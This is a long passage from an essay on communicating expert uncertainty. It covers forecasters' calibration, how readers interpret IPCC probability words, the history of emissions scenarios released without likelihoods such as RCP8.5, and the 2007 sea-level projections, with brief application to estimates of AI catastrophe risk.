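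Most of the loss in accuracy from using numbers came from the weakest estimators, since a percentage scale mainly gives poor forecasters more room for error. Among people who scored better than the median, those who used numbers did not do significantly worse than those who used words. This fits the tournament results, where precise numbers were most informative when they came from the best forecasters.

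In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman later studied a much larger group of officials, surveying 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023. They made over 60,000 estimates. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question.

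Some of the officials answered in phrases instead of numbers, and they were overconfident too. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The surveys recorded quick impressions, however, and careful analysis may produce better results. Friedman cites an earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident.

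He also had 689 of the officials read a short explanation before starting the survey. It said that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less extreme answers. The officials spent two minutes on it on average. Their mean score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who had not read it, and nearly all the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The improvement is impressive for two minutes of reading, but the group that read the explanation still scored worse on average than the 0.250 they could have had by always answering 50%. Because the officials were tested in a single sitting, the results also can't show whether the effect lasts.

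Another of the survey's experiments tested how the wording of a question affects probability estimates. Some officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false, so the way a question is worded has some influence on the answer.

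### How readers interpret probability words

Most of the evidence on how readers interpret probability words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability terms fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought the report's authors had in mind. The panel defined "very likely" as above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. For "very likely", only 3% of the volunteers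 who had no guide to the terms gave a range entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those who could open the official table whenever they wanted. For "very unlikely", about half of each group gave a range entirely above 10%.

Requiring the whole range to fit is a strict test, but readers also erred consistently towards the middle, taking high probabilities to be lower than the panel meant and low probabilities to be higher. People also differed a great deal in what they took a word to mean. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, most studies find that each person is fairly consistent in how they interpret a word. Someone who thinks "likely" means at least 75% will probably keep reading it that way, and may never find out that the writer meant 50%.

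Printing the numbers next to the words helps readers more than putting them in a table at the back. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues point out in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that readers often ignore such tables. Budescu and colleagues later repeated the experiment in 24 countries. In an article on the results, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that 27% of readers understood the panel's meaning from the usual presentation, and 40% did when the sentence included the numbers. Fordham University, where Budescu works, said that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

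Oddly, only 40% of people could report a number printed in front of them. Budescu suggested that readers may have let their own opinion of the event influence their answers. If he is right, this is a mild form of the substitution that critics blame on expert silence, and it occurred even though the experts had given figures. A printed range reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Another approach is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), used the interpretations of more than 300 Americans to draw up new bands for the climate panel's terms, then tested them on about 170 people in Britain and 200 in Australia. Readers' best estimates fell inside the panel's bands about a quarter of the time, and inside the new bands 40% to 50% of the time. Some of that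 gain came from widening the bands, since "very likely" now ran from 65% or 75% up to 100%. Readers are more likely to understand a term correctly when its band is wider, but they learn less from it.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on intelligence analysts, whose job includes writing and reading such phrases. They used 34 Canadians to set the bands and 27 Britons to check them. The British analysts' interpretations matched the official US bands 53% of the time and their own country's 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the best of the new sets of bands. The figures that analysts thought best matched "remote chance" averaged 17% among the British and 23% among the Canadians, well above the official US range of 1–5%. The samples were small and the answers very spread out, so a few people with extreme interpretations may account for much of this difference.

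### Agreement, evidence and trust

Readers can also draw different conclusions from two phrases that they take to mean the same probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, comparing "unlikely", the UN climate panel's term for a chance below 33%, with phrases like "a small possibility". In one experiment, 481 British residents took both phrases to mean roughly 20%. But 48% thought a scientist at an imagined round table was disagreeing with her colleagues when she called a temperature rise "unlikely", compared with 22% when she said there was "a small possibility" of it. Asked how much sea-level rise was "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

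The explanation seems to be that "unlikely" makes people think of reasons something won't happen, while "a small possibility" makes them think of reasons it might. The difference can affect what they do. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a computer game in which players who heard a landslide was "unlikely" were less inclined to evacuate than players who heard it had "a small probability".

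Numbers had a similar effect to the positive phrases. In another experiment, with 802 participants, people perceived more scientific agreement when they read a probability of 10–33% than when they read "unlikely". The number did not make them more worried about climate change, though the researchers had expected it to. The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) presented the findings as being about public trust, but the paper emphasizes effects on perceived agreement and evidence, which are related to trust but distinct from it.

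Other researchers have directly measured how communicating uncertainty affects trust. Their results bear on an expert's reasonable fear that a wide range will make her look as if she doesn't know her subject. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19, as a single figure or with a numerical range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the figure but had no effect on trust in the source. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, had earlier run four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, using texts on contested subjects like immigration and climate change. People's existing opinions affected whether they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

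So an expert probably won't lose much credibility by saying "between 5% and 40%" instead of "15%". But a COVID-19 statistic estimates something that people have counted, at least in part, and a range around it shows how good the counting was. Nobody has counted AI catastrophes, and it is less clear how the public would react to a range based on judgment alone.

### Rare, distant and unrepeated events

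The findings about readers are the most likely to hold for AI catastrophe. If people disagree about what "unlikely" means for a heat wave next decade, they will probably disagree about it for human extinction too. The disagreement may even be worse for extinction, because the outcome is so severe. *Lost in Translation*, a paper on how the climate panel's terms fare in other languages, cites experiments in which people took a probability word to mean a higher chance when the outcome was severe. An AI researcher who privately thinks the risk is 1% and calls it "remote" could leave one official believing it is 15% and another feeling that there is nothing to prepare for. Writing "about 1%" next to the word would not prevent every misunderstanding, but more readers got the intended meaning in all the experiments that tried something like it.

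The finding that precise numbers are more accurate doesn't apply as readily to AI forecasts. Superforecasters learned to distinguish 2% from 12% by answering hundreds of questions that closed within months and getting feedback on each one. An AI researcher who estimates the chance of catastrophe by 2040 has had no comparable practice. She may know far more about AI than any superforecaster and still be closer to the untrained volunteers at turning knowledge into probabilities. Using the official word scale reduced those volunteers' accuracy by only half a percent.

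Even so, a loss of accuracy that barely changes the Brier score can matter a lot to a decision. Suppose the true risk is 1% and the precaution described earlier has a threshold of 2%. An expert who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says 3% has an expected score of 0.0103. It would take a very large number of similar events to tell the two experts apart by their scores, yet the official should buy the precaution only if she believes the second. Because squared error changes so little with differences like this, the tournament results can't show how much precision is worth having for rare disasters.

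Friedman's calibration results also need care when applied to AI. He advises officials who think an outcome is unlikely to consider its chance closer to 40% than to 10%. That is sensible for his survey questions, where statements that officials put at 10% were true about a third of the time, but it would give an absurd estimate of the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth next year. Whether it suits AI depends on how often predictions of this kind come true, which is largely what people disagree about. A weaker but safer lesson is that people who feel certain are wrong much more often than they expect, which should worry someone who is sure that AI is harmless as much as someone who is sure that it will kill everyone. The mirrored questions also suggest asking half of a group of experts for the chance of catastrophe and the other half for the chance of avoiding one.

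It is also hard to say what caution would mean with AI. In the hostage story, the risky choice was to act, and numbers made people more inclined to hold back. An official who holds back on AI might delay the release of a powerful system or a law that would restrict it. If numbers make people want more information before taking any action, publishing a 10% estimate could slow regulation, which most people who publish such estimates probably don't intend.

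None of these experiments included an expert who refused to answer. Every participant who read about a risk got the experts' view in words, numbers or both, so the results don't directly show whether officials turn to worse sources when experts are silent. An adapted version of the hostage story could test this. Some officials would read that the analysts declined to estimate the chance that the hostages were in the compound, and would also see a television commentator's guess of 90%. Others would see the same guess alongside the analysts' 65%. If the officials without the analysts' figure were much more willing to send in the rescuers, that would be the first experimental evidence here for the substitution claim.

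## Climate emissions scenarios published without likelihoods

In 2000 a large group of experts declined to give any odds, which no expert in those experiments did. The IPCC had asked them how much greenhouse gas people might emit up to 2100. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES, 2000) presented 40 scenarios built around four storylines about population, economic growth and technology. The experts gave none of the scenarios a probability and picked none as a best guess. Climate scientists and official assessors went on using scenarios of this kind for a quarter of a century, so there is a long record of what people did about the missing odds.

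### Why the authors gave no odds

SRES describes predicting emissions accurately as "virtually impossible" because emissions depend on population, growth and technology, and nobody understands well how these interact. It adds that part of the uncertainty comes from factors the modellers have not thought of, which nobody can quantify even in principle. It also predicts that people will disagree about which storyline is most likely. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) explains that SRES emphasized four scenarios so that users would not be tempted to treat a middle one as the forecast.

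The difficulty of prediction is a weaker reason for omitting likelihoods than it seems. It counts against publishing a single figure, but a wide spread of probabilities would have expressed the difficulty quite well. Disagreement is a better reason, since an average can hide it. Even so, the authors could have published the range of their own odds. Kent had to find the range on the Board of National Estimates by asking its members.

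They also made some judgements of likelihood without calling them that, such as leaving out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios that lay far outside the rest of the literature. They were also instructed not to assume any new climate policy, so even the low-emission scenarios described a world in which governments took no further action on climate. Anyone who wanted the odds of a scenario would first have had to estimate the odds that governments would take no such action.

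### Schneider's objection and the reply

In 2001 the IPCC used the scenarios to project between 1.4°C and 5.8°C of warming from 1990 to 2100. The two ends of that range call for very different policies, but the IPCC did not say which was more likely. Stephen Schneider, who had argued for including likelihoods while the IPCC was debating the scenarios, objected in *Nature* that year. He wrote that policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the projected impacts were, and that without them analysts would be "left to work out the implicit probability assignments for themselves".

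Schneider thought that experts could help even without hard data. In The New Republic's *TNR Q&A*, he said that a probability being subjective and about the future "does not stop it from being expert", because it comes from people who understand the system as well as anyone does. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) summarized, but opposed, a more political version of the argument, which holds that decision-makers who get no odds from experts will make "their own politically motivated estimates".

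Climate scientists got there first. In July 2001 Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, cited Schneider's complaint and set out to attach probabilities to the IPCC's range. Because the SRES authors had given no likelihoods, Wigley and Raper treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. They combined each with 25 values for climate sensitivity, which is how far the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. They also used five values each for the carbon cycle, the effect of airborne particles and the mixing of heat into the ocean. That made

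35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375

runs of a simple climate model. In 90% of them the warming was between 1.7°C and 4.9°C, and in only 0.6% did it exceed 5.8°C. The median was about 3.1°C, so a reader who had simply taken the middle of the IPCC's range, 3.6°C, would have been half a degree too high by this reckoning.

But giving every scenario the same weight is also a judgement about probability, and a rather strange one. If the modelling teams had written ten more scenarios with heavy coal use, the calculated chance of extreme warming would have risen, though nothing in the world had changed. Wigley and Raper acknowledged that the assumption needed more investigation. They were climate experts who had to guess about energy and economics, which the SRES team knew more about.

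Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the SRES authors, replied to Schneider that emissions depend on human choices, so scientists cannot treat them like physical quantities. Research can narrow down climate sensitivity because it already has a true value, but people have yet to decide what emissions in 2080 will be. People may also react to the forecast. If experts announced a 70% chance of very high emissions, alarmed governments might cut them, which would help make the forecast wrong. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered such reactions largely intractable for forecasters, but saw plenty of room for combining scenarios with conditional probabilities.

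The difference raised in the reply is real, but people can still put odds on human choices. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project did so when they forecast whether North Korea would test a bomb, and the best of them did it well, although their questions covered months rather than a century. People's reactions to the forecast were also less of a problem for SRES than for most forecasts, because its scenarios already assumed no new climate policy. Its authors could have given odds conditional on that assumption, though they would still have had to guess how many children people would have and what engineers would invent.

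Nakicenovic later made a stronger case with Robert Lempert, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, about how officials should decide. The usual method is to estimate the probabilities and then choose the policy with the best expected result. Lempert and colleagues proposed starting from the policies. Analysts run each one through thousands of imagined futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and work out how likely those conditions would have to be before another policy became the better choice. That likelihood is a threshold, like the 2% in the precaution example. The official has to judge probability only at the end, when she decides whether she thinks the conditions are more or less likely than the threshold.

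Lempert and colleagues also argued that officials find expert probabilities most credible when they suit the officials' own values and priorities. If they are right, publishing odds would not end substitution, because an official could choose a convenient expert instead of a convenient number. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complained that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to prevent quantification. He noted that the economist Frank Knight, to whom they trace the idea, had envisaged putting scientifically grounded numbers on subjective uncertainty.

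### RCP8.5 becomes "business as usual"

After 2007, climate scientists wanted newer scenarios than SRES, and climate modellers needed them by 2010 to have results ready for the next IPCC report. Detailed scenarios of population, economics and energy would take longer, so researchers drew up four stopgaps, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). They named each after its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trap compared with preindustrial times, measured in watts per square metre. The highest was RCP8.5.

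Hausfather (2019) traced the history of RCP8.5 in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*. The researchers who published the pathways in 2011 chose RCP8.5 to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature, but stated that they attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of the four pathways. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues point out in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* that the modellers never designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely. Reading the 90th percentile as a 10% chance therefore repeats the assumption of equal likelihood that Wigley and Raper made in 2001.

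Many users took RCP8.5 for the expected future. Keywan Riahi, one of its creators, contributed to the confusion. The paper that introduced the scenario had his description of it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", by which he meant one at the high end of the many possible futures without climate policy. He told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. Hundreds of scientific papers then called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as did journalists. The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment claimed that emissions were tracking it. Glen Peters, a climate researcher based in Norway, objected that every scenario looks on track in its early years because modellers start them all from the same base year.

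Pielke and Ritchie argue that the IPCC also misused the scenarios, ignoring its own guidance by labelling RCP8.5 as the single business-as-usual scenario of the four. They count the misuse of scenarios among the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. Hausfather is gentler and blames poor communication between energy-system modellers and climate modellers. The two explanations are compatible. Peters thought that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers in either group still understood why the scenarios took the form they did.

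Users also favoured RCP8.5 for reasons that would have applied even if it had carried a probability. It was the only one of the four pathways created without assuming any climate policy, so it was an obvious choice for researchers comparing the world with and without policy. The detailed scenarios that should have offered more choice came out in 2017, about five years late. RCP8.5 was also technically convenient, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model and because the pathway resembled the high scenarios in earlier IPCC reports.

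A probability might still have helped. The 2011 paper contained a chart showing how high RCP8.5 sat among the published scenarios, and the researchers who missed the chart might also have missed a number. But "business as usual" would have looked odd next to "about 10%", and a reviewer or journalist could have noticed. Instead, users had a phrase that hinted at high odds, from an author who did not mean it that way. This is closer to Kent's "serious possibility" than to saying nothing about likelihood.

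### Later estimates of the odds

Researchers who needed likelihoods eventually began to estimate them. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) explains that scenarios without likelihoods are hard to use in a risk assessment and leave readers open to the usual biases in thinking about uncertainty. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) presents the judgements of a group of experts who, Hausfather reported, gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among all the possible futures without climate policy. Detlef van Vuuren, who had led the 2011 paper that attached no likelihoods, co-wrote the study. Hausfather also mentioned a study by the economist William Nordhaus and others, who put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century at 35%.

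In January 2020 Hausfather and Peters wrote in *Nature* that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They considered warming of about 3°C by 2100 more plausible, and they recommended assigning probabilities to the emissions scenarios. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) called this argument "decades old". Schneider had already argued that users would supply their own probabilities if experts did not. They agreed that RCP8.5 was not among the most likely scenarios, but they objected to a single set of best-estimate probabilities, which could give officials "a false sense of certainty" and lead to expensive corrections if events turned out differently. They preferred that planners begin with modest steps, watch for warning signs and change course at agreed trigger points.

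An invented sea wall shows what they had in mind. Suppose a town can build a low wall for £100 million or a high one for £180 million. It can also put a low wall on stronger foundations for £104 million and raise it later, if necessary, for another £80 million. If it builds the ordinary low wall and turns out to need a high one, it has to start again and pay the full £180 million. Let p be the chance that it will need the high wall. Ignoring interest and inflation, the average costs in millions are

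- ordinary low wall: 100 + 180p
- low wall on strong foundations: 104 + 80p
- high wall now: 180.

The strong foundations are the cheapest choice for any p between 4% and 95%. An expert who puts p at 5% and another who puts it at 35% can both recommend them, so the town doesn't need to settle their disagreement. But if p is 0.5%, the ordinary low wall is £3.5 million cheaper. With a flexible plan, a rough probability is good enough, though the town still needs to know whether the danger is worth planning for. The objection to a single set of probabilities also doesn't rule out publishing several, with the reasons for each.

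In its sixth assessment report, the IPCC judged the likelihood of scenarios such as RCP8.5 to be low, without giving a number. Sarofim and colleagues, several of whom worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, published numerical estimates in 2024. They started with 10,000 emissions projections that other researchers had derived from experts' judgements about population, economic growth and emissions per unit of economic output. The experts had taken into account the climate policies they expected. Sarofim and colleagues ran each projection through a simple climate model 1,001 times, using different settings that all fitted the historical record. They treated the 10,010,000 runs as equally likely and counted how many exceeded each level of forcing.

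| Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | Chance of exceeding it in 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.53% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 6.0 | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| 4.5 | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| 2.6 | 99% | 95% | 86% |

The RCPs' creators published these four levels without likelihoods in 2011, and the likelihoods turn out to be very unequal. A user who had seen such a table would have had trouble calling the top row "business as usual".

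The ten million runs do not improve the expert judgements they start from. Emissions exceeded those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, in only 0.03% of the projections. The chance for radiative forcing is higher, mainly because the climate model allows for natural processes leaving more carbon dioxide and methane in the air than expected. The model leaves out thawing permafrost, which could raise that chance further. Sarofim and colleagues advise some scepticism about the extremes of their distribution for reasons like these. They also mention another team whose median emissions for 2100 were almost double their own.

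The 5%, 35% and 0.5% are also answers to different questions. The experts who gave 5% were considering only futures without climate policy, while the 0.5% includes the chance that governments will act. Quoting any of these figures without its condition can easily make the experts seem to disagree more than they do, or to have changed their minds.

### Retirement in 2026

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios that climate modellers would run for the next IPCC report. They dropped the 8.5 scenario, writing that its emissions had "become implausible" given the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policies and recent trends in emissions. Sarofim and colleagues had wanted to keep a scenario at that level, partly because the world might still reach it after 2100.

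The designers again gave no probabilities, but their reason differed from that of SRES. They accept that researchers can now make probabilistic projections of emissions, but object that these depend on methods and subjective judgements that the field does not widely share. They still give readers more information about likelihood than SRES did. They require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood", and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. However, they do not give a number for "non-negligible". Sarofim and colleagues used 1% as the threshold at which a high scenario matters for policy, and acknowledged that others might choose a different one.

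The final versions were also meant to come without likelihoods. Van Vuuren and colleagues left those judgements to other researchers, who could make them once the emissions figures were finished. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, expected the figures in September 2026. In the meantime, they estimated the warming by 2100 if the world follows the provisional medium scenario: a median of 2.8°C, a 90% range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C, and about a 2% chance of reaching 4°C. They give no odds that the world will follow that scenario. The SRES team had tried not to offer a middle scenario that looked like a forecast. The new set has one called "medium", which its designers anchored to current policy, and many readers will presumably take it for the prediction.

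On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". He also said "good riddance" to the scenario, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck*. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, found the claim misleading because the revision was scheduled and partly reflected the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels. On the blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, called the update "totally normal". After UN climate talks failed later in the year, Trump posted that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell's *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (2026) reports that this had not happened and that Trump was most likely distorting the same new scenarios, which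 came from other scientists, not the UN group.

Expert silence is not much to blame for these posts. By 2026 experts had published odds for RCP8.5 several times, and the IPCC had judged its likelihood low. The old label may be more to blame. Many scientists had spent years describing the scenario as the expected future, so they had more to admit when it was withdrawn than if everyone had known it was a long shot. Trump might well have said the same thing anyway. Hausfather and colleagues found it ironic that he criticized high-emission scenarios while his administration was rolling back climate policy, since the new "high" scenario explores a future in which governments do that. To put odds on that scenario, an expert would have to forecast the behaviour of politicians who read, and misread, the scenarios, which is an example of Grübler and Nakicenovic's difficulty.

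### The substitution claim, part by part

Emissions scenarios give better evidence that users will supply odds when experts omit them than any of the intelligence cases do. Wigley and Raper supplied odds openly and explained why. The researchers who wrote "business as usual" did so without a calculation, and probably without noticing that they were judging likelihood.

It is much harder to call these people less informed, because they were climate scientists and official assessors. Most of them knew more about the atmosphere than the scenarios' creators did, but less about coal reserves and economic growth. Schneider's side had worried about politics, and interest groups did care about the odds. Pielke and Ritchie cite a 2012 review by van Vuuren and others, which recalled that some environmental organizations strongly criticized SRES for omitting likelihoods. The omission seemed to suggest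 that emissions might fall a little without any climate policy. This is evidence that campaigners asked experts for odds, but not that they supplied odds that a government then used.

"Business as usual" was plainly a bad description of RCP8.5 by the 5% estimate from 2019, but it might have looked better in 2011. Sarofim and colleagues describe an estimate from about 2009 that combined probabilistic emissions with a range of climate responses. It put median warming by the end of the century as high as 5.1°C and gave a 5% chance of forcing above roughly 11.6 watts per square metre, so 8.5 was well within the expected range. If the creators of RCP8.5 had asked those specialists for a probability, they would have got one above 10%, which would have made the label easier to defend. The estimates fell later, mostly because clean technology got cheaper and governments adopted policies, so it would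 be unfair to judge people who used the scenario in 2011 by the 0.5% estimate from 2024.

The effect on decisions is the least certain part. Planners who expect RCP8.5 may build sea walls higher than they need or abandon property unnecessarily, and Sarofim and colleagues suggest that many of them would do better to use the 6.0 scenario, which has a 25% chance of being exceeded. To confirm that such harm has occurred, someone would have to find a case where planners built a wall or abandoned a village because they relied on the label, and would have chosen differently if they had been given the 5% figure.

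In emissions policy, the label mainly distorts estimates of how much policy and technology have achieved. The new medium scenario represents 1.7°C of avoided warming if the world was heading for RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues think the average of the older no-policy scenarios is a fairer starting point, which reduces the gain to about 0.7°C. A government that believed the larger figure would overestimate its progress, but it would have good reason to cut emissions either way. Hausfather and Peters wrote in 2020 that the need to limit warming did not depend on having a 5°C future to compare it with.

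## The missing ice-sheet figure in the 2007 sea-level projections

The IPCC gave no odds for emissions, but its authors routinely give them for physical changes such as warming, under rules about when to do so. In February 2007 they projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors could not agree on how large it might be. This omission was easier to overlook than the missing odds on emissions, because readers still got a number.

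### Likelihood and confidence at the IPCC

IPCC authors have two scales for expressing uncertainty. One of them, the likelihood scale, gives the probability of an outcome. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defined the versions of both scales for reports after the 2007 one.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
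| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These bands overlap, unlike those in Directive 203. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", so an author who calls it "likely" is correct but tells readers less than she could. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution when authors know enough to give one.

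The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against treating it as a probability. In the 2007 report, however, confidence levels were probabilities, with "medium confidence" meaning about 5 chances in 10, according to the website Understanding Uncertainty. The IPCC therefore had two probability scales, confidence and likelihood. When the IPCC (2010) set out to make the working groups consistent, it noted that the physical scientists of Working Group I had mostly used likelihood, while Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, had used both.

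The 2010 rules let authors withhold a likelihood. If they barely understand a process or cannot measure it, they should describe only the evidence and the extent of agreement, without stating a confidence level. If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they can state confidence but not likelihood. Once they can defend a range, they should give its likelihood if possible. Readers can assume high confidence behind a likelihood unless the authors say otherwise. Under these rules, Hayden would have had to state explicitly that his "almost certain" judgment on al-Kibar was made with low confidence, which is roughly what he did.

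Some of the other advice would have helped in the intelligence cases. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know, a mistake similar to Obama's "fifty-fifty". Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so members should write down their own estimates before any discussion. Kent's board could have discovered that way that its members' estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. Authors should also report what they can about unlikely but severe outcomes, in words if they have no numbers, but this advice came three years too late for the ice sheets in the 2007 sea-level projections.

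### What the 18 to 59 cm included

An ice sheet can raise the sea by melting at its surface or by flowing faster into the ocean. Glaciers at the edges of Greenland and West Antarctica had recently sped up, and no model could reproduce the change. IPCC (2007) therefore estimated that faster flow had added about 0.3 mm a year to sea level between 1993 and 2003, and assumed in its projections that this rate would continue unchanged.

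Stefan Rahmstorf, who had attended the IPCC's Paris meeting as a member of the German delegation, worked through the sum on the blog RealClimate (2007). For the scenario with the most warming, the central estimates in centimetres were

28 (expansion of warmer water) + 12 (glaciers) − 3 (snowfall and melting on the ice sheets) + 3 (ice flow) = 40.

The two ice-sheet terms cancel, because the models projected that Antarctica would gain more ice from snowfall than Greenland would lose by melting. Anyone who used this central estimate was assuming, probably without knowing it, that the two ice sheets together would add nothing to sea level by 2095.

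The authors also tried two other assumptions. If the recent acceleration was temporary, the sea would rise 2 cm less. If ice flow increased in step with temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm. They stressed that they could not assess the likelihood of any of the three assumptions, but they included only constant flow in the published total, which made it look like the assumption they believed.

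There were other reasons not to treat 59 cm as an upper limit. The range covered the middle 90% of model results, which the authors did not consider the same as a 90% chance. It ended around 2095 and left out the extra warming that would follow if the land and oceans absorbed less carbon dioxide. The models had also underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003 when the observed rate was 1.8 mm. In *Sealevelgate*, Rahmstorf (2010) made rough corrections, adding 15 cm for the extra warming and 5 cm for the missing years to get 79 cm. He then increased that by half to account for the models' past error, which gave 119 cm.

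He told readers that the last step was not sound science and that he only wanted to show how different an equally plausible figure could be. One reader pointed out that the models might be off by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed proportion, which would give 85 cm.

### Why the authors gave no estimate

In 2001, a different team of IPCC authors judged that the West Antarctic ice sheet would be stable until 2100, and gave an upper limit for how fast it might disintegrate in later centuries. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed scientists and studied IPCC documents to find out why the 2007 report contained no such figure. The main reason was new evidence that parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than the models allowed. This discredited the models without supplying anything better, so learning more left the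 experts less able to give a number.

The IPCC's organization made agreement harder. *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, by the climate scientist Judith Curry, reprints passages in which O'Reilly and colleagues say that new writing teams and a new chapter structure added to the uncertainty about the ice sheet. Other contributors to the same report faced wide disagreement about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and they published the full range of estimates with probabilities.

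In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues used interviews with ice-sheet scientists to identify three other things the IPCC authors could have done. They could have used the old models with printed warnings. They could have set several rough estimates side by side, though few had been peer reviewed. Or they could have published the same total and called it a probable lower bound, which would have needed no new science.

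Working Group II did publish a range in its volume of the IPCC (2007) report. Its rates of sea-level rise from ice loss ran from a few metres over millennia to as much as a metre per century. It had "medium confidence" that 1–4°C of warming would cause at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly West Antarctica, to disappear over centuries to millennia. A harbour authority could not have used this range to plan for 2100, but its publication shows that the IPCC's rules did not force authors to omit an estimate. *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* (O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues, 2011) reports that ozone specialists had also found ways to summarize what they knew when their models failed.

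The authors had a reasonable defence. Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said that many people wanted them to extrapolate recent trends but "we dug our heels in", because they did not know enough to give an answer. A few years of fast ice flow might have been temporary. Several authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgment possible with the information available. *Assessing Assessments* (O'Reilly 2009) reported that some of the people involved thought they had been brave and others thought they had made a serious error. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that the authors may have been right not to force a consensus, but suggest that they could have published the range of their disagreement.

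Another explanation is that scientists fear overstating a danger more than understating it. The climate scientist James Hansen described this tendency in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). Brysse and colleagues argue that researchers tend to err "on the side of least drama", and consider refusing to give any estimate perhaps the extreme case. They describe how NASA scientists warned in 1992 that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

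This may well have influenced the ice-sheet authors, but its effect is hard to separate from ordinary caution about bad models. The people O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The researchers themselves were not neutral, since Michael Oppenheimer, who co-wrote all three joint studies, had publicly criticized the omission in 2007.

### How readers used the range

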